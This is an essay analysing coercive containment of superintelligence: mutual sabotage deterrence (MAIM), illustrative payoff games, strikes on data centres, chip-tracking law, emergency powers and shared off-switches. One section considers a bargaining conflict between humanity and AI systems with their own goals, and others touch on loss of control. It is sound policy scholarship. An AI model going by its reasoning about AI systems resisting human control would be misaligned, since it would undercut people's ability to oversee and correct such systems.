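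Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation will arise by default and would be stable, because sabotage is easier than defence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. A state that stopped to fix these weaknesses would fall behind in AI. Each government would therefore not rush to build superintelligence, because it would expect the attempt to fail.

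If threats were enough for containment, the outcome might not be very bad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that countries might police themselves to avoid provoking an attack. The harm would grow with the number of threats governments had to carry out.

### How reliable sabotage has to be

A simple game with invented payoffs shows when the threat of sabotage would work. Two states each choose between restraint and racing for superintelligence. Each state gets 60 points if the present balance of power holds, 100 if it wins the race, 20 if its rival wrecks its project, and 0 if its rival wins. The chance that a state detects a rival's project and sabotages it in time is *p*.

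Suppose the rival holds back. A state that also holds back gets 60. A state that races gets 100 if it escapes sabotage and 20 if it doesn't, which averages 100 − 80*p*, where *p* is the probability of sabotage. Restraint is at least as good when 60 ≥ 100 − 80*p*, which means *p* is at least 50%. In general, the threshold is (W − R) / (W − S), where W is the value of winning, R the value of restraint and S the value of being sabotaged.

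This condition is hard to meet because *p* is the chance that a state both detects a project and stops it. If the state has a 70% chance of detecting the project and a 70% chance of then stopping it, *p* is only 49%.

A state that expects its rival to race needs even more confidence in its own sabotage to justify holding back. If it holds back, it keeps the present balance (60 points) only if its sabotage works, so restraint is worth 60*p*. If it races too, sabotage might wreck both projects (20 points each), one might survive (100 for its owner and 0 for the other), or both might survive with equal chances of winning (50 each on average). Racing is then worth 50 − 30*p*², and restraint is better only if *p* is above about 63%.

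| Chance that sabotage works | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Restraint 60, racing 68 | Restraint 24, racing 45 | Both race |
| 55% | Restraint 60, racing 56 | Restraint 33, racing 41 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 70% | Restraint 60, racing 44 | Restraint 42, racing 35 | Both hold back |

In the middle row, a false rumour could start a race that neither side wants.

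The threshold also depends on how much a state loses from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as it would if the programme were attacked. In the game, this raises the payoff for being sabotaged from 20 to 60. The threshold then becomes 100%, so a state has nothing to lose by going ahead and risking sabotage.

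To deter such a state, a rival would have to threaten more than the project itself, David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Abecassis helped draft MIRI's proposed halt, but the essay gives his own views. He distinguishes denial, which makes the forbidden project fail, from punishment, which makes its owner regret it even if it succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable. Abecassis thinks sabotage could only delay AI, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

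Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This argument supports adopting MAIM, but in making it they concede that MAIM might not contain the danger.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

Other models lead to different conclusions mainly because their assumptions differ. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a game played once, each does better by sabotaging the other. The result is mutual sabotage, which neither can escape by stopping alone.

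Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. One possible explanation is that a state that wins the race to AGI may never face a later round. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

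*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The paper's basic model assumes that both countries have the same information and choose only once, at the same time. It also assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI, so it can't show whether sabotage would prevent AGI altogether.

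In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They borrow two assumptions from people who favour racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. If both are true, rivals have good reason to attack the leading project. The leader could avoid this danger only if it could keep the project secret, if its rivals didn't see what was at stake, or if they thought they could win.

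The leader would also risk losing control of a system able to defeat a superpower. Even if it kept control, whoever ran the system could overpower the country's own democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They don't argue that the two assumptions are true, so their conclusion matters most to people who already accept them.

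The earlier game can also include the risk of losing control. If the winner has a 20% chance of losing control and getting 0, winning is worth 80 instead of 100, and the threshold for *p* falls from 50% to 33%. If the chance is 40%, winning is worth only 60, the same as restraint. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would then need no threats to do the same. Governments' fear of the technology would keep the danger low, so the result would be an agreed pause rather than coercive containment.

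### Seeing a race in time

Containment by sabotage, threats or war depends on governments knowing what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Abecassis adds that even developers can't predict exactly how capable their next model will be, and a foreign intelligence agency has to judge this from a distance.

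It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks suggests acting when a rival sets thousands of AI systems to work on AI research without people. Abecassis considers this dangerously late. He also points out that a company could hand research over to AI gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify a strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas outsiders could hardly tell if a laboratory had automated a little more of its research.

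Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state may need inspections before it can make a credible threat. Experts also disagree about whether inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

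Poor information would become more dangerous the longer the standoff lasted. If each side had a 2% chance each year of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance of thirty years without such an attack would be only about 30% (0.98⁶⁰). Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can't tell how much progress their rivals have made. Successful sabotage would make that period last for decades.

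### Damage, repair and dispersal

Governments would also have to keep doing enough damage to contain AI development. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage spoils a training run, developers can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, but he has not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development.

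Suppose a project needs two years of uninterrupted work, and a rival's attacks undo six months of progress each year. The project will still finish, but in four years instead of two. To stop it completely, the attacks would have to undo a full year's progress every year.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages disrupted banking and payments. The attack shows that drones can shut down data centres and that civilians suffer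 when they do. But Iran was fighting a war, not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence, and hitting three sites is much easier than disabling a superpower's whole AI industry.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He recommends that the United States make its AI industry still harder to attack by hiding, dispersing and protecting data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to win the race or restrict AI progress.

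MAIM requires nearly the opposite policy. Hendrycks and Khoja want states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, because the arrangement works only while each side's projects remain exposed. In the game, protection lowers *p*. If *p* began at 70% and fell by three percentage points a year as data centres became better protected, it would drop below 63% in the third year and below 50% in the seventh.

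The disagreement is partly about how much a winner would gain. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so no state would get a sudden chance to dominate. If winning is worth only 70 points, the threshold for *p* is 20%, and states can protect their data centres without making a race much more tempting. The same protection could remove the reason for restraint if winning is worth 100.

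*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles and become dangerously unstable. MAIM might therefore be safest in its early years, while governments still have options milder than missiles.

### Strikes that could start a war

A threat to bomb a data centre works only if the rival believes the bombing might happen. Suppose a government has discovered a rival's project and a strike has a 70% chance of stopping it. Suppose also that defeat is worth 0 points, avoiding defeat is worth 60, and a major war is worth −100. If doing nothing means certain defeat, a strike that doesn't start a major war is worth 42 points on average (0.7 × 60), so striking is better than waiting only when the chance of war is below about 30%. If doing nothing carries only a 50% chance of defeat, waiting is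 worth 30 points, and the acceptable chance of war falls to about 8%.

Whether a government attacks could depend on what it believes about superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every missile. A country that lost the race to AGI could still protect itself with nuclear weapons, so it would have less reason to risk war beforehand. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders might attack anyway if they believed their deterrent was about to fail.

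Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity and may start a war over ambiguous signs. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, and that MAIM reduces it by encouraging governments to discuss their limits and begin with small acts of sabotage. Their answer is reasonable if governments would otherwise race, but much less so if they would accept gradual progress in each other's AI.

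Nuclear deterrence, the obvious comparison, lasted through the Cold War and beyond. It depended on each superpower being able to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, states strike before the rival has attacked anyone, which Mazarr says inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. Protecting data centres could undermine MAIM, even though protecting nuclear missiles made the Cold War safer. Progress towards superintelligence may also be harder to identify than a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable.

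Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently. They say a state can expect more sabotage without knowing who attacked it. But uncertainty about the attacker could widen a conflict. If a Russian team secretly wrecked an American data centre, the United States might blame China and retaliate against it.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely MAIM is to work. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. Delaney had earlier worked with Peter Wildeford on a more sceptical essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably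 won't work*, which questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead.

Delaney's 25% includes delays as short as six months, so it is not the chance of a lasting standoff. He treats persistence as a separate question that depends on verification. If one in five of these cases lasted thirty years, the overall chance of a thirty-year standoff would be 5%, but the one in five is a guess. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend MAIM to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold "for some years", until governments can replace it with something easier to verify.

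### What happened in 2026

Governments may not yet see AI the way MAIM requires. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, states have not already threatened or sabotaged each other's AI projects. One answer is that they don't believe a decisive moment is near.

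Americans began discussing strikes more openly in August 2026, when Jacob Stokes of CNAS recommended that US officials rehearse a crisis in which China is close to AGI, to work out when and how they might intervene. He also wanted diplomatic channels with China on AI, but the strikes got most of the attention, as in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

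In China, 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) reported that the think tank had proposed extreme measures such as attacking Chinese data centres. The headline attributed the idea to American anxiety, and the expert it cited was Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute. Stokes and Peng were not speaking for their governments, although Stokes was advising the US government. But the episode shows how easily people on the other side could mistake preparation for a decision to attack.

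Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### War as a brake on AI

If deterrence failed, the war might hold AI back. CFG's "Hot war" ends before showing whether this happens, and the available estimates are vague. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for "months or years". Delaney thinks a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years, because the electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the country. Such an attack would also damage the power grid that hospitals and water supplies depend on.

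Better methods would gradually make up for lost chips. The computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year, according to the estimate behind MIRI's proposed halt. At that rate, even if nobody built more chips, researchers could make up for the loss of 90% of the world's chips in just over two years, or 99% in just over four. War would probably slow research as well, so the delay could be longer, but surviving chip factories would shorten it.

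A five-year delay could be extremely valuable if safety researchers used the time well, but it would continue beyond that only if something kept preventing recovery. The two sides might keep bombing each other's new factories, or the winner might occupy the loser and ban advanced chips. In the second case, the danger would depend on how well the winner controlled its own laboratories, as it would under any single ruler.

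Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that a much stronger country can keep attacking a weaker one's programme. Under MAIM, two superpowers would have to do this to each other, and each attack could start a nuclear war.

### Why the two sides might settle

Most conflicts don't end in war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model that Fearon developed in 1995. Suppose two states are fighting over something worth 100 points. State A has a 60% chance of winning, and the war would do 15 points of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 45 points to A and 25 to B, so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 45 and 75.

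The two sides may still fail to agree. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 55 points, and there are only 100 to share. An expected change in power can also ruin a deal. If B expects A's chance of winning to rise to 95% next year, B will also expect A to insist on at least 80 points then, leaving B with no more than 20, so B would do better to fight now and get 25.

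In an AI race, neither side can measure the other's progress well, and a breakthrough could suddenly change the balance of power. Limits on AI would reduce the second problem by slowing such shifts. Two governments tired of sabotaging each other's data centres would therefore have a strong reason to agree on limits and inspections. If they reached a treaty, mutual sabotage would have been a temporary stage, though the treaty might still rely on the threat of force.

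Goldstein applies the model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and different goals. He thinks a settlement would be harder to reach than one between states, because people can't easily measure what AI systems can do and their power may grow quickly. The two sides may also lack shared limits on fighting, such as sparing cities, because AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own. He suggests capping increases in AI capability, measuring it better, designing AI systems to be more like people, and giving them a role in democratic politics.

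A peace based on threats between people and AI systems would be hard to classify. If the danger is loss of control, that has already happened, because people are negotiating with systems they no longer command. If the danger is a war with AI, the peace might count as coercive containment, but only while the two sides stayed roughly equal. Goldstein's model does not cover AI systems dramatically stronger than people, since they would have little to lose by fighting.

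## What planners would do differently

A ministry can find out whether a future with lasting coercion belongs in its scenario set by scoring a decision with and without that scenario. Suppose it is considering a registry of who owns each advanced AI chip and where the chip is. It could have no registry, let a single security agency run one, or set one up under an independent board, with a law that closes the registry after five years unless parliament renews it.

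The ministry starts with three futures. In the first, AI progress stalls and a registry is mostly a waste of money. In the second, a company trains a dangerous model in a hidden data centre, and officials need to find it quickly. In the third, the great powers sign a treaty that limits AI, and each wants proof that the others are complying.

The added future is a bad but stable outcome. After terrorists attack with a virus that AI helped them design, the government declares an emergency that lasts thirty years. Its surveillance prevents further attacks, but the government also uses chip records to find and shut down opposition groups that run their own AI.

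### A regret table

The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how far an option's score falls below the best score in that future.

| Option | AI stalls | Hidden project | Treaty | Lasting emergency (added) | Largest regret, first three futures | Largest regret, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registry | 90 (0) | 20 (60) | 50 (30) | 40 (20) | 60 | 60 |
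| One security agency | 80 (10) | 80 (0) | 75 (5) | 20 (40) | **10** | 40 |
| Independent oversight and expiry date | 75 (15) | 65 (15) | 80 (0) | 60 (0) | 15 | **15** |

Across the first three futures, the security agency looks best because its regret is never more than 10. Adding the lasting emergency raises its largest regret to 40, and the registry with oversight becomes the best choice. Having no registry also does fairly badly in the emergency, since the government would raid homes and offices to find computers.

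Small changes can reverse the result. If the overseen registry expired just before the hidden project began, it might score 35 in that scenario instead of 65. Its largest regret would then be 45, and the agency would win. The agency would also win if it scored more than 45 in the lasting emergency, perhaps because its staff had a strong tradition of refusing unlawful orders.

The emergency government might also abolish the oversight board. Both registries would then score 20 in that future, where having no registry would be best at 40. Each registry's largest regret would be 20, so the overseen registry would no longer have an advantage. A planner who recommends oversight has to explain why it would survive the emergency.

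Comparing options by their largest regret ignores how likely each future is. If the first three futures are equally likely, the overseen registry scores better on average than the agency only if the probability of the lasting emergency is above one in nine. A planner who ignores probability can justify almost any option by inventing a terrible enough future, which is a good reason to have someone else check the scenario.

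### Planning for capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of comparison to a whole government. They start from what officials must be able to do in a crisis, because they think this is easier to work out than which crisis will come. A flu pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms.

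The choice of scenarios can also distort a plan. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national planning were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. To avoid this, they sort AI crises into loss of control, concentrated power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and vary three yes-or-no features within each class. For concentrated power and biological attacks, one feature is whether the actor has the authority to use AI in that way. A planner therefore has to consider harm from people acting within their legal powers.

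The team listed 65 capabilities, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability is needed, whether a government could improvise it, how well it would work and what harm it would do. The worst harm rating covers damage that continues for years after the measure ends, or that falls on people who faced little of the original risk. Harm from a surveillance system that outlasts its purpose would fit that description.

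A government then picks a decision rule. One "minimax" rule keeps every capability that has no substitute. A "misuse-averse" rule admits only capabilities that take state money and effort without endangering other people. In a pilot, most rules produced nearly the same ranking, with coordination between institutions near the top. Preparing for existential crises as well as lesser catastrophes added only powers to cut off computing, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government that wanted to silence its opponents would find those powers very useful. The team had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities and treats the results as illustrations.

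Raters decide when officials would use a capability by asking what a "good-faith government" would do. This is a sensible test of whether a government is prepared, but it can't show what happens when the government holding the power acts in bad faith. Raters could score each capability a second time, assuming that the government mainly wants to stay in office.

### Putting a price on the story

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the people who write frightening scenarios from the people who judge them. The idea comes from a US terrorism insurance programme that gives insurers a detailed account of an imaginary attack, such as a radioactive car bomb at a particular junction in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. For AI, an agency would write the scenario and independent underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency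 would then publish the results and begin another scenario.

An event's expected yearly cost is the number of times it is likely to happen in a year multiplied by the average loss. An attack with a 1% chance each year and a cost of $200 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. An analyst who studies only past events might have a 25% chance of thinking of this attack, and so would underestimate the yearly cost by $1.5 billion on average.

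Separating the two jobs can also reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters can give a terrifying story a probability close to zero. Tetlock found that detailed stories make people overestimate probabilities, and the separation might not fully prevent this, since the underwriters read the same details.

The method fits coercive containment poorly because it deliberately leaves out risks that change slowly, and a surveillance state does much of its harm gradually. In the paper's example of prevention, a government monitors AI systems and searches laboratories if someone asks an AI for lethal chemicals that are easy to make. The formula selects whatever action most reduces the expected loss from the attack, without subtracting any harm from the surveillance.

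Planners could correct this by writing a second story, set thirty years later, and asking the underwriters to price that too. If surveillance reduced the expected cost of attacks from $2 billion to $500 million a year, it would be worthwhile only if it did less than $1.5 billion of harm a year. Some of that harm, such as fear of speaking freely, is very hard to price, but leaving it out counts it as zero.

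The Centre for Future Generations also recommends that governments pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

### Four questions for any safety measure

Few ministries will build a full table for every proposal. A shorter check is to ask what would make the measure dangerous in a lasting emergency:

- Who holds the monitoring power?
- What else can they see with it?
- Who can end it?
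- What happens after an emergency?

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is a good test because it would create something like the registry in the example. It is meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced chips to China. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In November, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Laiba Rehman, 2026) reported that legislators were negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members also want in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

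The Commerce Secretary would exercise the power after consulting other departments. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from American companies and "ping-based" checks among the options. In a ping-based check, a chip answers a signal from a trusted server, and the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from the server. Certificates could leave most of the detailed records with the company, whereas pings could give officials a location for every chip.

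Officials might later see more than a chip's location. PRIA's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version of the bill, says the Commerce Department would study "workload verification", or checking what computations a chip is running. If the Secretary found extra measures appropriate, the department could require them within two years. Another PRIA summary says the Secretary could keep records of each exported chip.

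The bill sets some limits. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out requiring a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside an approved area). On the other side, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems that use the chips. If so, hackers might gain access to those systems.

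Deciding who can end the monitoring is awkward because the bill covers exported chips, so many of the people it affects can't vote in American elections. PRIA describes a yearly review, for three years, of whether to add or replace the secondary requirements. That review would be stronger if it also covered whether officials still need each requirement.

Less intrusive enforcement is also possible. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced that the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling. Their tips could help officials find particular crimes without tracking every chip. But monitoring can be too weak to be useful. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so smugglers might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

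### Emergency powers and access to models

An expiry date does little to limit a power if the person who holds it can renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis, so it has lasted more than 45 years. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did in 2019.

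MIRI's draft agreement for a halt to AI development handles urgent changes better. The head of its technical body could change key thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would initially make up the council and would both have to agree, so either could end the change. The same requirement makes the agreement's main limits hard to end, because they stay in place until both governments agree to amend them.

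Limits on who can use AI models raise similar problems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) accepts that nobody can responsibly give an unverified stranger real help with making a pathogen, but objects that the public has no say in many of the choices about access. It also argues that when a democracy centralises AI, it competes with China at something authoritarian governments do better.

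Planners could design an access scheme that does fairly well on the four questions. An outside body could decide which researchers qualify, and companies could keep researchers' queries private unless a query sets off an alarm. Rejected applicants could appeal, and access could widen once good vaccines or other defences exist.

The scheme also has to cover insiders. *AI-enabled coups* warns that chief executives or officials could cite security to demand exclusive access to the best systems. Keeping the public out would make a coup easier if nobody checked what the insiders were doing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists rules for internal use as one way a leading state could show that it won't abuse powerful AI.

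### Dividing control of superintelligence among rivals

If people can control a superintelligence at all, rival military powers could share that control so that no single ruler has it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest a version of this, and *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, an EA Forum post, describes another in more detail. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few secure sites and coordinate development there. The body and each member state could monitor the work and halt anything dangerous. They would share off-switches, and in extreme cases one state could intervene alone. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a simpler arrangement, in which the two countries jointly back one leading laboratory.

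Countries have good reason to agree early to share power and resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of getting all of it. Once a state has won, it no longer has that reason to share. A promise made beforehand would therefore need something to enforce it, such as off-switches that other states already hold.

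Forethought suggests a different safeguard, which is to design a superintelligence that refuses to crush weaker countries. Those countries would still need a way to check that nobody had retrained it.

Several owners with off-switches could stop a tyrant, but they could also stop each other by mistake or use the switches for blackmail. If five states each had an independent 3% chance of doing either in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 14% in one year (1 − 0.97⁵) and 78% over ten. Requiring several states to agree before a shutdown would reduce mistaken shutdowns, but it would let a few states protect a dangerous project.

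States might also misjudge each other's strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. Putting the chips at shared sites would help, provided nobody had a secret project elsewhere. Such a project could be hard to detect. The EA Forum post cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which involved about 40,000 people. Western intelligence did not learn its true size until defectors revealed it.

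A more basic weakness is that the rival powers sharing a superintelligence could agree to suppress everyone else. Other countries would then face a cartel instead of a single ruler, which could easily be a bad but stable outcome.

Dividing control between states also does little to protect people from the concentration of power within their own state that Katzke and Futerman warn about. The EA Forum post acknowledges this danger and suggests that less competition might let countries avoid automating so fast that leaders no longer depend on their citizens. But a president who personally held the country's off-switch could still threaten to use it against the legislature.

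Divided control probably protects better against one country ruling the world than against governments oppressing their own people. A safer version would also divide power within each country and company, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend.

### Signs that a temporary measure is becoming permanent

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments revisit their plans at signposts agreed in advance. For a temporary safety measure, useful signs would be:

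- Legislators renew it without new evidence about the original danger.
- Officials use it against people or crimes that the original law did not cover.
- The government moves emergency powers into ordinary law.
- The agency stops publishing how often it uses the power and how often it makes mistakes.
- Contracts for staff and equipment run well beyond the expiry date.
- Spending on alternatives, such as vaccines, falls while spending on surveillance rises.

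Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. A long contract, for example, may just be cheaper. If several appear together, an independent body should review the measure before anyone renews it.

In France, for example, a 2023 law passed mainly for the 2024 Paris Olympics let the authorities test AI analysis of camera footage at large events until 31 March 2025. An official evaluation found that the software worked well for some tasks and poorly for others, but parliament voted to extend the test until 2027 as part of a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. A bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then proposed extending the test until the end of 2027.

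The reasons for keeping the software outlasted the Olympics. The court stopped the first extension, which shows that a check worked, but it ruled on procedural grounds and legislators could try again. The software was not introduced to contain a danger from AI, and a government that believed its surveillance was preventing biological attacks would have a much stronger argument for renewal.

### Could safeguards leave governments too weak?

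A government under too many restrictions might fail to contain a real danger. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated. A response to one of these scenarios could fail if a court had suspended a needed capability or parliament had let it lapse. The team also judged that governments could improvise very few of these capabilities once a crisis began.

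Legal safeguards could also weaken international enforcement. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that leaders might be unwilling to commit to the military action that restraining AI could require in extreme cases. A long list of safeguards could make them more hesitant and make rivals more confident that they could cheat. Coordination would become harder if AI development spread to more countries.

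Most safeguards need not slow a government down in the first days of a crisis. The law can let officials act immediately and then require them to justify their actions to someone else within thirty days. An oversight board can keep members with security clearance on call. Governments can train staff and prepare equipment in advance without switching on any surveillance.

Limits on what a measure can do may make it easier to adopt. Nvidia says it does not want backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips, and the CAIS Action Fund points out in response that the Chip Security Act does not require them. Foreign buyers may also be more willing to accept a location check if they know the American government can't use it to shut down their hospitals. *The Closing Window* suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to take enforcement action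 abroad.

Some safeguards against government abuse reduce a government's power to deal with the dangers of AI. Without a kill switch, officials who learned that smugglers had moved ten thousand chips to a hidden data centre would have no way to turn them off. They would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or an air strike, any of which could do more harm than the switch. A ministry that rejects kill switches because a future government might abuse them should decide in advance what it would do about smuggled chips.
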